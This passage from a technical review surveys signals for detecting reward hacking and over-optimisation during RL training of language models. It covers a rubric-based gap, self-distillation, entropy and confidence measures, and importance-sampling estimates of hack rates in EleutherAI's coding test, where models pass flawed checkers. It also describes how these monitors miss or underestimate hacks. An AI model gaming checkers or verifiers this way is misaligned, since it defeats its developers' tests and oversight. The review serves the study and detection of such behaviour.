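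Reading some of the answers is simpler than measuring the gap. If 10% of them are obvious hacks, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one. Reading works well for catching gibberish or bare lists, but less well for catching a missing detail in a medical answer. The two methods catch different problems, and a developer can do both.

### The gap becomes the training target

A measure is most useful for monitoring when training does not optimize it directly. Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation (RGSD), which Rezaei and colleagues developed a month after the original paper on the gap, trains on a measure closely related to the gap.

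RGSD starts with two copies of the same model. The teacher sees the prompt and the rubric, and its weights never change. The student sees only the prompt and writes one response. At each token of that response, both copies give a probability distribution over the next token, and training moves the student's distribution towards the teacher's. With $\pi_\theta$ for the student and $\pi_0$ for the teacher, the quantity that training reduces is

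$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{s} D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<s}),\; \pi_0(\cdot \mid x, C, y_{<s})\big)\right]$$

where $s$ runs over the tokens and $D$ is a clipped Jensen–Shannon divergence. This divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, and it stays finite even when they share no likely tokens. Like the gap, the loss is small when the model writes much the same with and without the rubric. But it uses the student's own responses and a frozen teacher.

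Rezaei and colleagues compared RGSD with GRPO, which used GPT-4o-mini as its verifier. RGSD raised scores by an average of 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science across four models and two benchmarks per domain, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for GRPO. Most configurations had only one seed, so these differences are too small to favour either method. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, including those on ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions. Its last two rows come from GPT-5.4's check of HealthBench answers at step 450.

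| Qwen2.5-7B | Untrained | GRPO | RGSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricHub, medical | 25.1 | 35.5 | 37.0 |
| HealthBench | 23.5 | 32.9 | 30.1 |
| RubricHub, science | 32.4 | 36.3 | 35.9 |
| ResearchQA | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.2 |
| Medical claims per answer | about 16 | 38.4 | 25.8 |
| False claims | about 30.5% | 45.1% | 35.1% |

RGSD made no verifier calls during training, while GRPO needed about a million in the medical runs. GRPO did better with a stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, scoring 39.2 on the science rubrics, compared with 35.9 for RGSD, and almost matching RGSD on the medical ones.

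The results show that moving a policy towards its rubric-conditioned copy can improve its answers, at least as measured by a rubric, which supports the idea behind the gap. But the share of false claims also rose by about 4.5 points under RGSD, even though RGSD has no verifier to exploit. The rise was much smaller than under GRPO, but it suggests that a policy can become less accurate as it becomes more like its rubric-conditioned copy.

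The RGSD results don't show that the divergence can be used to choose a stopping point, because Rezaei and colleagues used an external judge to choose the checkpoint. GPT-5.4 scored the model every 50 steps, and they reported the checkpoint with the highest score on the RubricHub prompts from the training domain. The choice mattered less for RGSD than for GRPO, since with RGSD both Qwen2.5 models kept improving until the final checkpoint in medicine and ended within 0.8 points of their peak in science.

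Other methods also make the gap harder to interpret. *Enhancing Rubric-based RL via Self-Distillation* adds a forward KL term to rubric-based RL. When none of the policy's responses meets a criterion, the method adds that criterion to a teacher's context and trains the policy towards the teacher's distribution. Zheng and colleagues likewise combined GRPO with a teacher that sees the rubric. In such runs, the loss itself should close part of the gap, so a smaller gap is weaker evidence that RL has improved the answers. Developers who use these methods need a stopping signal that the loss doesn't target.

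### Some of the gap can't close

On the RubricHub prompts, RGSD achieved only about 20% in medicine and 11% in science of the improvement that the untrained models got from seeing the rubric. One reason is that the prompt doesn't reveal everything in the rubric. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that, under forward KL, a student can at best match the average of the teacher's distributions over all the contexts the teacher might have seen.

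Suppose half the rubrics for questions about burns require the answer to begin with cooling and the other half require it to begin with pain relief. With the rubric, the policy always begins correctly. Without it, the best the policy can do is give each beginning a probability of 0.5. This leaves a divergence of $\log 2 = 0.69$ nats at that point, however long training continues. The gap may therefore stop changing because the policy has inferred all it can from the prompt, even though the policy could still improve in ways that don't affect the gap.

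The gap can also mislead when a reasoning model mentions the rubric in the thinking it writes out before answering. When Rezaei and colleagues gave the rubric to two Qwen3 models, between 70% and 73% of the medical reasoning traces referred to it explicitly, with phrases such as "That's criterion 2", even though the prompt told the models not to. A policy that can't see the rubric would assign such phrases very low probability, so they would widen the gap regardless of the answer's quality.

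Rezaei and colleagues left the reasoning out of their loss, but leaving it out of the gap could cause the opposite error. The reasoning is still in the prompt-only policy's context when it scores the final answer. If the reasoning lists the criteria, they are in that context too, and the gap will look smaller than it is. A developer would have to remove the reasoning from the context as well, or find a way to stop the model from mentioning the rubric.

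### Imitating a better-informed copy can make a model worse

The gap is a reliable sign of improvement only if the policy answers better with the rubric and gets better as it becomes more like the rubric-conditioned policy. The first condition doesn't guarantee the second. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 difficult mathematics problems, with and without the correct solution in its context. With the solution, its average score rose from 0.30 to 0.98. Its responses also shrank from about 13,000 tokens to 1,900, and words that signal doubt or checking, such as "wait" and "maybe", fell from 182.5 per response to 8.8.

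The researchers then trained the model on 800 correct responses that it had written with the solution in view. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. Training on 800 correct responses written without the solution lowered it only to 51.0%. A model that is given the solution doesn't need to explore or check its work, as it would if it had to solve the problem itself. Self-distillation on the model's own responses also lowered its AIME score, by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly.

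A full solution reveals much more than a rubric usually does, and the harm was smaller when Kim and colleagues gave the teacher less information. They also point to chemistry results in which self-distillation improved performance quickly. So while the mathematics results don't establish that a narrowing gap is a bad sign in medicine or science, they show that a policy can get worse by imitating the far better answers it gives with extra information. The increase in false claims under RGSD may have a similar cause, if the student learned to make specific claims as confidently as a teacher that could read them in the rubric.

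The extra information can also be wrong. Gkountouras and colleagues gave the teacher a solution that reached the model's own most common answer, without checking whether it was correct. This raised accuracy by up to 12 points overall but lowered it on problems where the model was confidently wrong. The divergence between teacher and student cannot reveal these errors because, as *Know Thyself, Teach Thyself* (2026) points out, it is the same whichever answer is correct.

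## Do simpler probability measures show the same turning point?

Measuring the gap requires a rubric for every evaluation prompt. Without rubrics, a developer can still measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point, how it spreads probability over possible next tokens, or how confident it is in its answers. These measures are easy to compute, and researchers have studied some of them for years. But most of them keep moving in the same direction for the whole run, so a developer can't use them to tell when the answers stop improving.

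### Distance from the starting model

The gap estimates a KL divergence between two contexts of the same checkpoint. KL divergence can also compare two checkpoints in the same context. If $\pi_0$ is the policy before RL, the usual measure of how far checkpoint $t$ has moved is

$$d_t = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi_0)}$$

To estimate it, a developer samples responses from the current policy and scores them with both sets of weights.

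Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes with this distance. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model, a network with 6 billion parameters that scores responses, in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller reward models. They then trained policies by RL against the smaller models and tracked the gold score, which is a reference reward in the terms used here. The gold score rose and then fell, and this formula fitted it well:

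$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ governs the early gains and $\beta$ the later losses. Setting the derivative $\alpha - \beta - \beta \log d$ to zero gives the peak:

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta\, d^*$$

Because $\alpha/\beta$ is in the exponent, a small change in either constant moves the peak a long way. The table shows this for invented values of $\beta$, with $\alpha = 1$.

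| $\beta$ | Distance $d^*$ at the peak | KL divergence at the peak | Gold score at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 0.35 | 6.4 | 41 | 2.24 |
| 0.30 | 10.3 | 106 | 3.09 |

A developer who believed that $\beta$ was 0.30 would stop at a KL divergence of 106. If $\beta$ was really 0.40, the gold score there would be 0.69, which is 38% of the best gain. The opposite mistake does less harm, since stopping at 20 when $\beta$ is really 0.30 keeps 80% of the best gain.

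A developer can find these constants only by fitting the curve to gold scores, so they need a held-out reward check to know which distance marks the peak. Gao and colleagues could hold $\alpha$ constant across reward models of different sizes, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. They found no pattern as clear for the amount of preference data, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that they gave no explicit law for it. A developer therefore can't calculate the peak from the size of the dataset.

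The distance $d$ doesn't show when the peak has passed, because it rose throughout RL. With no KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Plotting $d$ therefore adds little to the step count. Adding a KL penalty didn't help, because the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty worked like stopping early, and the developer would still have to decide how early.

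### Can a developer reuse the peak from another run?

Distance would be more useful if the peak came at the same KL divergence in every run. Gao and colleagues found some evidence for this when they trained policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. Both reached their highest gold scores at almost the same divergence. A developer could find the peak by training a small policy and scoring it with an outside grader, then stop a larger run at the same distance.

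This wouldn't work across training methods. Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Its gold score followed a different curve, $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, and its KL divergence was much smaller than RL's, at only about 10 nats even for the best of 60,000 responses. They also warn that a policy can change in ways that increase the KL divergence without affecting any reward, while a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a lot.

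Policy size mattered more in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024). Direct preference methods train on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. They need no separate reward model and generate no new responses during training. The researchers tested the best-known method, Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, with seven settings for how tightly the loss held the model to its starting point. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

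The win rates rose and then fell as the distance grew. Many of the loosely constrained runs did best after only a quarter of a pass through the data. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, moved much further from its starting point than the larger ones and began to get worse almost immediately. The largest, with 6.9 billion, was less prone to this, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. So a distance that is safe for one model may be too far for another.

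The formula of Gao and colleagues also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well, so the data don't favour either formula. The choice matters if a developer fits a curve to the early part of a run and extrapolates to find the peak, because two curves that agree on the early data can peak at different points.

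### The probability of good answers

If a developer has a set of good answers, another simple measure is the average per-token log-probability that the policy gives them. In direct preference training this often falls, even for the preferred answers, though we might expect it to rise as the policy improves. It can fall because the loss only requires the preferred answer to become more likely relative to the rejected one.

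Rafailov and colleagues explain why a fall need not be a bad sign. Developers usually fine-tune the starting model on the preferred answers first, so these answers resemble samples from $\pi_0$. If $y_w$ is a preferred answer, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi_t(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)}\right] \approx -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_t)$$

The fall in log-probability then also measures distance from the starting model, but with the two policies swapped. The win rate again rose and then fell as this distance grew. The probability of preferred answers had to fall somewhat for the model to improve, but too large a fall was harmful.

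Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-Optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, examined this more closely by training the 7-billion and 35-billion-parameter versions of Cohere's Command R with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss. The training datasets were UltraFeedback, which has 62,600 examples, and a private set of more than 100,000. They measured quality by using a reward model to compare each model's answers to 433 prompts with those of other models, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

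Models tended to win most often when the probability they gave the preferred answers was in the middle of the range rather than the highest. A curve with a single bend fitted this relation with about a quarter less error than a straight line. A wider margin between preferred and rejected answers didn't reliably help, and with DPO and IPO, very wide margins went with worse results after about 1,000 steps.

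The best value also depended on the task. Models that gave preferred answers a higher probability did better on two tests of factual recall, while those that gave them a somewhat lower probability wrote more varied answers and did better on the open-ended prompts. A developer would need to measure performance on the intended task to choose a target value.

The frozen gap, which also scores fixed text, could likewise widen while the policy is still improving.

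### Entropy and probability mass over the top ten tokens

Since the probability of preferred answers can fall too far, Shi and colleagues looked for a sign of when to stop. They proposed two measures of the policy's next-token distribution. Let $\pi_{(i)}$ be the probability of the $i$-th most likely token. The top-10 mass is the total probability of the ten most likely tokens, and the top-10 entropy measures how evenly the policy divides its probability among them:

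$$M_{10} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \pi_{(i)}, \qquad H_{10} = -\sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i \log_2 p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\pi_{(i)}}{M_{10}}$$

A fall in either measure is supposed to be a warning. To see why, suppose the preferred answer in the burn example continues "Cool the burn under" with the word "running". The table gives invented probabilities for three tokens, instead of ten, at four possible points in training.

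| Next token | Start | Improved | Too far, entropy falls | Too far, mass falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| running | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| cool | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| hot | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| **Mass** | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| **Entropy (bits)** | 0.77 | 1.24 | 0.59 | 1.55 |

At first, "running" loses probability to "cool", which is also a good continuation, so entropy rises and the answers become more varied. If training continues, a bad token may get most of the probability, and entropy falls. Alternatively, probability may shift to hundreds of unlikely tokens outside the list. Entropy within the list then stays high, but the list's total probability mass falls.

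The entropy in the third case would be the same if "running" had a probability of 0.85 and "hot" had 0.05. Entropy depends on how concentrated the probabilities are, not on which token has them. Shi and colleagues can interpret a fall in entropy as a warning only because they also know that the preferred answers are becoming less likely.

With DPO and IPO, entropy rose early in training and later fell, and Shi and colleagues report that its turning points often coincided with those of the win probability. With the hinge loss, entropy kept rising while performance got worse, but the top-10 mass fell. The DPO and IPO result is the best evidence in this section that a simple measure can locate a peak, but it comes from comparing learning curves by eye. Shi and colleagues don't say how many steps separated the turning points or how much quality a developer would have lost by following the signal.

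The hinge result is also a problem for anyone who wants to use these measures on a new training method, because someone who watched only the entropy would never have stopped. Stopping when either measure falls would avoid this, but it would make false alarms more likely.

Shi and colleagues suggest stopping when entropy drops below a threshold, but a developer would have to choose the threshold with care because the paper is inconsistent about the entropy scale. It gives the logarithm's base as 2, which makes the maximum entropy over ten tokens 3.32, but elsewhere it gives the maximum as 1, which fits base 10.

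### Entropy during reinforcement learning

Entropy usually starts falling early in RL, so a rule that ended training when entropy began to fall would stop many useful runs near the start. *R^3* (2026) cites earlier findings that this fall limits exploration and makes performance level off too soon.

How fast entropy falls might be more informative. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), entropy fell faster when a model learned from its own majority answers than when it learned from correct answers. Training on the majority answers eventually ruined the model. But a developer would need a comparison run with correct answers to know what speed is normal.

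The level of entropy was no better at predicting which models would train longer before collapsing. He and colleagues trained a base model and a fine-tuned model from each of the Qwen and Llama families, using each model's own majority answers as the training signal. The base models started with higher entropy, which should have left them more room to explore, yet they collapsed sooner. They conclude that changes in entropy result from what training does to the policy and aren't enough to predict how well it will learn.

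Near-zero entropy can be a sign that a run has collapsed. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) describes runs that rewarded a model for low entropy. In the worst run, coding accuracy peaked at 15.8% at step 20 and ended at 8.3%. By then, the model was producing degenerate text up to the maximum response length, about 8,174 tokens per response, and its entropy was close to 0.007. A KL penalty didn't prevent collapse with this reward. An alarm for near-zero entropy would have caught the failure, but probably well after the best checkpoint.

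These studies don't test entropy as a way to choose a checkpoint when a weak outside verifier supplies the reward. The turning points that Shi and colleagues found may not carry over, since their training methods changed entropy differently than RL does.

### Training a model to be confident

Confidence seems more closely related to quality than entropy or distance are, because models are often more confident when they are right. Researchers have used confidence as the reward so that training needs no correct answers. He et al. compared five such rewards on mathematics problems. In the table, $U$ is the uniform distribution over tokens, and $H$ is the entropy of the next-token distribution.

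| Reward | Formula for response $y$ | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{\lvert y\rvert}\sum_s \mathrm{KL}(U \,\Vert\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<s}))$ | slow decline |
| Low token entropy | $-\frac{1}{\lvert y\rvert}\sum_s H(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<s}))$ | repetitive text |
| Per-token log-probability | $\frac{1}{\lvert y\rvert}\sum_s \log \pi(y_s \mid x, y_{<s})$ | repetitive text |
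| Probability | $\prod_s \pi(y_s \mid x, y_{<s})$ | very short answers |
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common one in the group, otherwise 0 | slow decline |

The failures result from how each measure is calculated. Multiplying probabilities favours short responses because every extra token makes the product smaller. Averaging over tokens removes that incentive, but a policy can then raise its average by repeating text to which it assigns high probability.

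The per-token log-probability in the table is also used to compute the gap, but here the policy writes the response from the prompt alone, so the log-probability measures only the policy's confidence.

In their main experiment, He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems with the majority-vote reward. At first, accuracy on three competition benchmarks matched or exceeded the accuracy from training with correct answers. Later, accuracy fell while the training reward kept rising. They also varied four training settings for each of the five rewards, and performance eventually declined under nearly every combination. When they combined the most stable settings, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

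### Why accuracy rises before it falls

He and colleagues explain the early gains by what they call sharpening. Suppose the policy gives its most common answer to a problem with probability $p$. If an update fully optimised the majority-vote reward under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the new probability $p'$ would satisfy

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts with probability 0.40 would go to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. Real updates move only part of the way, but He and colleagues prove that the probability still approaches one if the most common answer stays the same and each update makes it more likely. This holds whether or not the answer is correct.

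In a direct check, the same model was trained on 25 problems, one at a time, with the per-token log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether that answer was right or wrong.

Sharpening raises accuracy if the most common answer is usually right. Suppose a policy answers each of six problems correctly 60% of the time. On each of four others, it is correct 30% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer more often. Its average accuracy is 48%. Once it always gives its most common answer, it gets six of the ten problems right, so accuracy rises to 60%.

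Accuracy would then stay at 60%, so sharpening alone would produce a plateau. It doesn't explain why accuracy later collapses, or why the collapse depends on the number of training problems. He et al. found that training on 32 or 128 problems was stable for 600 steps, while 512 or more led to collapse.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation based on the parameters that problems share. Take $N$ problems with two possible answers each, and let $z_i$ be the log-odds that the policy gives the first answer to problem $i$. Ding writes

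$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

where $u_i$ affects only problem $i$, $v$ affects every problem, and $\lambda$ is the strength of this shared influence. In a real model, $v$ could be a preference for a particular number or answer format. Each $u_i$ receives only $1/N$ of the training signal, so individual problems sharpen more slowly as $N$ grows. The shared parameter collects the signal from all of them, so its growth rate doesn't depend on $N$. With enough problems, the shared preference takes over before the policy has settled on separate answers, and it ends up giving the same answer to everything. The majority-vote reward is then perfect, because all the samples agree.

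The critical number of problems is approximately

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\, \ln\left[F^*/F(a)\right]}$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the random fluctuation that starts the process, and $a$ is the size of the initial log-odds. $F(a)$ is the speed at which a single problem sharpens, and $F^*$ is the maximum of $F$. For groups of three samples, $F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$, where $p$ is the probability of the preferred answer. With the other terms fixed, raising the initial $p$ from 0.62 to 0.73 makes the critical number about nine times larger. If $p$ starts above about 0.79, a small shared preference dies out however many problems there are. This fits the finding that models with higher initial entropy collapse sooner.

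Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. This is strong evidence for the mechanism in that model, though a small network on an artificial task may behave differently from a large one. Ding's predictions for individual runs ranked them by risk, but were no more accurate than always predicting collapse.

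The theory also suggests a simple check for whether the policy has started giving the same answer to different problems. This would catch the most obvious form of collapse, but when Ding added a bonus for balanced answers, the Transformer collapsed along a different shared direction and still lost accuracy. Open-ended responses are harder to monitor this way because they have no short final answer to count.

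### Confidence can rise while accuracy falls

In both the experiments and the theory, the policy becomes more certain during the early gains and during the collapse, so its confidence shows no turning point. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics with majority answers and saw the same improvement followed by collapse. The share of majority answers that were correct gave an early warning, falling steadily before performance dropped sharply. Training remained stable when they left out the wrong majority answers, but both the warning and the remedy require knowing which answers are correct.

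In an example of the opposite case, He et al. trained a model on 32 problems chosen so that almost all of its majority answers were wrong. The model became confident in those answers, yet its scores on two competition benchmarks improved. So rising confidence in wrong answers to the training problems doesn't show that the model is getting worse on other problems.

Most of these results come from runs that used confidence as the reward, and optimising a measure tends to make it misleading. The rubric runs of Mahmoud and colleagues did not directly reward confidence, so it might be less misleading there. But if the verifier repeatedly accepts the same kind of mistake, the policy should still become more confident in that mistake.

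One way to avoid this is to use another model's probabilities. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) rewards a response for being predictable to a separate model whose weights stay fixed. Gorbett and Shirazi trained Qwen2.5-0.5B this way and had other language models compare its answers with those of the untrained version. The trained model won 70.0% of comparisons when the probabilities came from a larger Gemma model and 63.0% when they came from Qwen2.5-0.5B itself. It still won 55.8% when they came from a randomly initialised model, so part of the gain didn't depend on the second model's knowledge. The experiments didn't include long runs, where the policy might learn to write predictable but poor text. The method also still relies on a kind of outside judge, although the second model supplies only probabilities, not verdicts.

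### The Model Collapse Step

He and colleagues also use the timing of the collapse to assess the initial model. They train a model on its own majority answers and record the Model Collapse Step, the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of rewards that match those the correct answers would have given. A later collapse suggests that the model's initial confidence was a better guide to correctness.

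The test is meant to help choose a model before the main RL run. Across seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary RL with correct answers. The test used about 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven models with ordinary RL. In the fast version of the test, the models collapsed at steps 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195. Much of the correlation could come from the wide gap between the three early models and the four late ones, so it is uncertain how well the test separates two good candidates.

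He et al. describe the test as needing no correct answers. The training doesn't need them, but measuring reward accuracy requires them by definition. A developer without an answer key would need a substitute for reward accuracy, such as a sudden change in entropy or response length, and would have to check that it gives the same ranking.

The Model Collapse Step comes too late to use as a stopping point for a run, because the best checkpoint is long past by the time fewer than 1% of the rewards are correct.

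### How the measures compare

Mahmoud and colleagues didn't compare the gap's peaks with turning points in entropy or confidence, so a simpler measure might have done equally well on the same runs. The gap still has better evidence behind it in RL than any simpler measure does. A fair comparison would compute all of these measures at the same checkpoints and see which measure picks the best checkpoint.

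| Measure | What it needs besides the policy | What it does around the peak | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the starting model | the starting weights | keeps rising | the best distance varies and takes a held-out reward to find |
| Log-probability of good answers | a set of good answers | often falls before and after the peak in preference training | the best value depends on the task |
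| Top-10 entropy | nothing | often turned with quality under DPO and IPO | kept rising under the hinge loss; usually falls from early on in RL |
| Top-10 mass | nothing | fell as quality fell under the hinge loss | untested as a stopping signal in RL |
| Confidence or majority agreement | nothing | keeps rising | can rise while accuracy falls |
| Model Collapse Step | a separate training run and correct answers | comes long after the peak | can't choose a checkpoint |
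| Self-internalization gap | a rubric for each prompt | peaked within 100 steps in six runs | misses faults outside the rubric and many separate hacks |

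## Can log-probabilities warn of a hack before it becomes common?

Most of the measures discussed so far describe the policy as a whole, so they barely change when a hack appears in only a few responses. Yet RL can amplify even a rare hack, because the algorithm reinforces it whenever it gets a high reward. Suppose a policy uses a hack once in 100,000 responses. We would expect about ten cases among the million or so responses in one of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, even if training didn't make the hack more common. A developer who checked 3,000 responses before the run would have only a 3% chance of seeing one.

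Importance sampling can estimate such small probabilities from far fewer responses. It uses the policy's log-probabilities but also needs a way to recognise the hack.

### How importance sampling works

Importance sampling draws samples from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which the rare behaviour is common, and then corrects for the difference between the two distributions. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) applied it to inputs, sampling more of those likely to make a model produce a particular rare token. A developer can apply it to the opening words of a response to estimate a hack rate.

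Suppose a policy reasons in writing before it answers. In one response out of 1,000, the reasoning opens by discussing the checker. Half of those responses end in a hack, and no others do. The true hack rate is therefore 0.0005, so 100 ordinary samples would probably contain no hacks. The developer instead supplies the opening of each response and lets the policy write the rest. Half of the supplied openings discuss the checker.

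| Opening | Probability under the policy | Probability under the proposal | Weight | Hack rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discusses the checker | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 50% |
| Anything else | 0.999 | 0.5 | 1.998 | 0% |

The weight is the first probability divided by the second. If $z_i$ is the opening of response $i$, $q$ is the proposal, and $h_i$ is 1 for a hack and 0 otherwise, the estimated hack rate is

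$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i h_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(z_i \mid x)}{q(z_i \mid x)}$$

Of 100 responses, about 50 discuss the checker and 25 of those are hacks. Each hack counts for only 0.002, so the estimate is 25 × 0.002 / 100 = 0.0005, which is correct.

### When the estimate is too low

The method is much less reliable if the proposal misses the usual route to a hack. Suppose that responses with ordinary openings also end in a hack, by accident, 0.5% of the time. The true rate is now 0.0055, and most hacks come from ordinary openings. But the sample contains only about 50 responses with ordinary openings, and there is a 78% chance that none of them ends in a hack. The estimate then stays at about 0.0005, an eleventh of the true rate. If one does end in a hack, its weight of 1.998 raises the estimate to about 0.02, nearly four times the true rate. The estimate is right on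 average, but a single attempt usually comes out too low.

*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that, under fairly general conditions, estimating the probability of a rare event takes roughly $e^{K}$ samples, where $K$ is the KL divergence from the distribution of the policy's hacked responses to the proposal. A divergence of 10 nats requires about 22,000 samples, and 20 nats about 485 million. With far fewer than that, the estimate is very likely too low.

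A common warning sign is a low effective sample size (ESS), which is meant to give the number of direct samples that would be as informative as the weighted ones:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

With 100 responses, the ESS is 100 if all the weights are equal, but only about 1 if one response carries 99% of the total weight, because the estimate then depends almost entirely on that response.

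*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) criticises this formula because it ignores what the samples are used to estimate. In our example, the weights are the same with or without accidental hacks, so the ESS is about 50 in both versions. Yet the 100 weighted responses are worth about 67,000 direct samples when every hack follows a discussion of the checker, and only about 55 when most hacks are accidental. A high ESS can also mislead, because sampling directly from the policy gives equal weights and a perfect ESS even if the sample is far too small to contain the hack.

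Checking how much the weighted results vary has a similar weakness. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that an estimate can pass this check long before it is accurate, because a rare response with a very large weight doesn't affect the measured variance until it appears in the sample.

### EleutherAI's test on coding problems

By April 2026, EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, had tested whether importance sampling could reveal a growing tendency to hack. The group used GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model, and about 1,200 coding problems. Each problem came with a flawed checker, a hint about the flaw and a secure checker. A solution counted as a hack if it passed the flawed checker but failed the secure one.

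The model learned to hack through supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate examples, not through RL. Fine-tuning allowed more experiments and gave a more predictable learning curve, and the researchers had run into software problems with RL. *Investigating reward hacking*, an earlier EleutherAI post, reports that hacking was harder to elicit with RL than expected.

A good opening should lead to hacks and be text that the model might plausibly write itself. To find such openings, the researchers used a method they call reasoning interpolation. They fine-tuned a second copy of the model on hacked solutions with the reasoning left out, let this copy reason before answering, and used the first words of its reasoning as openings for the model under study. At the first checkpoint, five-word openings from the copy had an average log-probability of −15.8, compared with −28.8 for openings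 written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a difference equivalent to a factor of about 440,000 in probability. The copy's openings led to hacks 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for Claude's.

Even so, the estimates were poor early in training. The table compares them with the hack rates measured by sampling without a supplied opening.

| Checkpoint | Estimated hack rate | Measured hack rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
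| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% | about 97,000 times too low |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% | 60 times too low |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% | 90,000 times too low |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% | 35 times too low |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% | 5.5 times too low |
| 76 | 140% | 35% | 4 times too high |
| 228 | 110% | 61% | 1.8 times too high |

(The ratios EleutherAI lists for checkpoints 6 and 25 are ten times further off than its own rates imply.) The formula can produce the impossible estimates above 100% because it doesn't force the weights in a sample to average one. The estimates became roughly right only once hacks were common enough to find by ordinary sampling.

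The early hacks explain much of the error. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the hacked responses contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" in their reasoning, compared with 16.7% at checkpoint 44. Most early hacks seem to have been accidents that followed ordinary reasoning, but the supplied openings led the model towards deliberate hacking. The second version of the example above has the same problem.

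### Could the trend still give a warning?

A biased estimate can still be useful if it rises before hacking becomes common. EleutherAI therefore tried to predict which kinds of hack would exceed a rate of 10% by the end of training. For each kind, the researchers fitted a line through the estimates from the first two or three checkpoints and used its slope as the prediction. Six of the 16 cases passed 10%. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a case that passed 10% has a steeper slope than one that didn't.

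| Measure | First two checkpoints | First three checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, openings from the fine-tuned copy | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Importance sampling, openings from another model family | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Importance sampling, openings written by Claude | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Log-probability of example hacks | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The simplest measure, in the last row, did no better than chance. It scores hacked solutions placed directly after the prompt, with no reasoning in between. This model normally reasons first, so the probability of writing a hack immediately may be a poor guide to how often its reasoning leads to one.

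The perfect score in the first row is weaker evidence than it appears, because eight of the ten negative cases came from control training on unrelated data and only two came from the model trained to hack. A measure that recognised the hack-trained model but could not tell one kind of hack from another would have an expected AUC of 0.90. To score 1.00, the measure also had to rank two kinds of hack below the other six from the same model, which has a 1 in 28 chance of happening at random. EleutherAI itself says that two such cases are too few to support a confident conclusion.

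EleutherAI gives further reasons to think the task was too easy. The hacks used for training and testing were similar in style and format, while the control data looked quite different. In a real run, the model could also find a hack that nobody had thought to monitor. The write-up is also unclear about how much the model had to generalise. It says training and testing used different kinds of hack, but its training details list the test problems as the training set.

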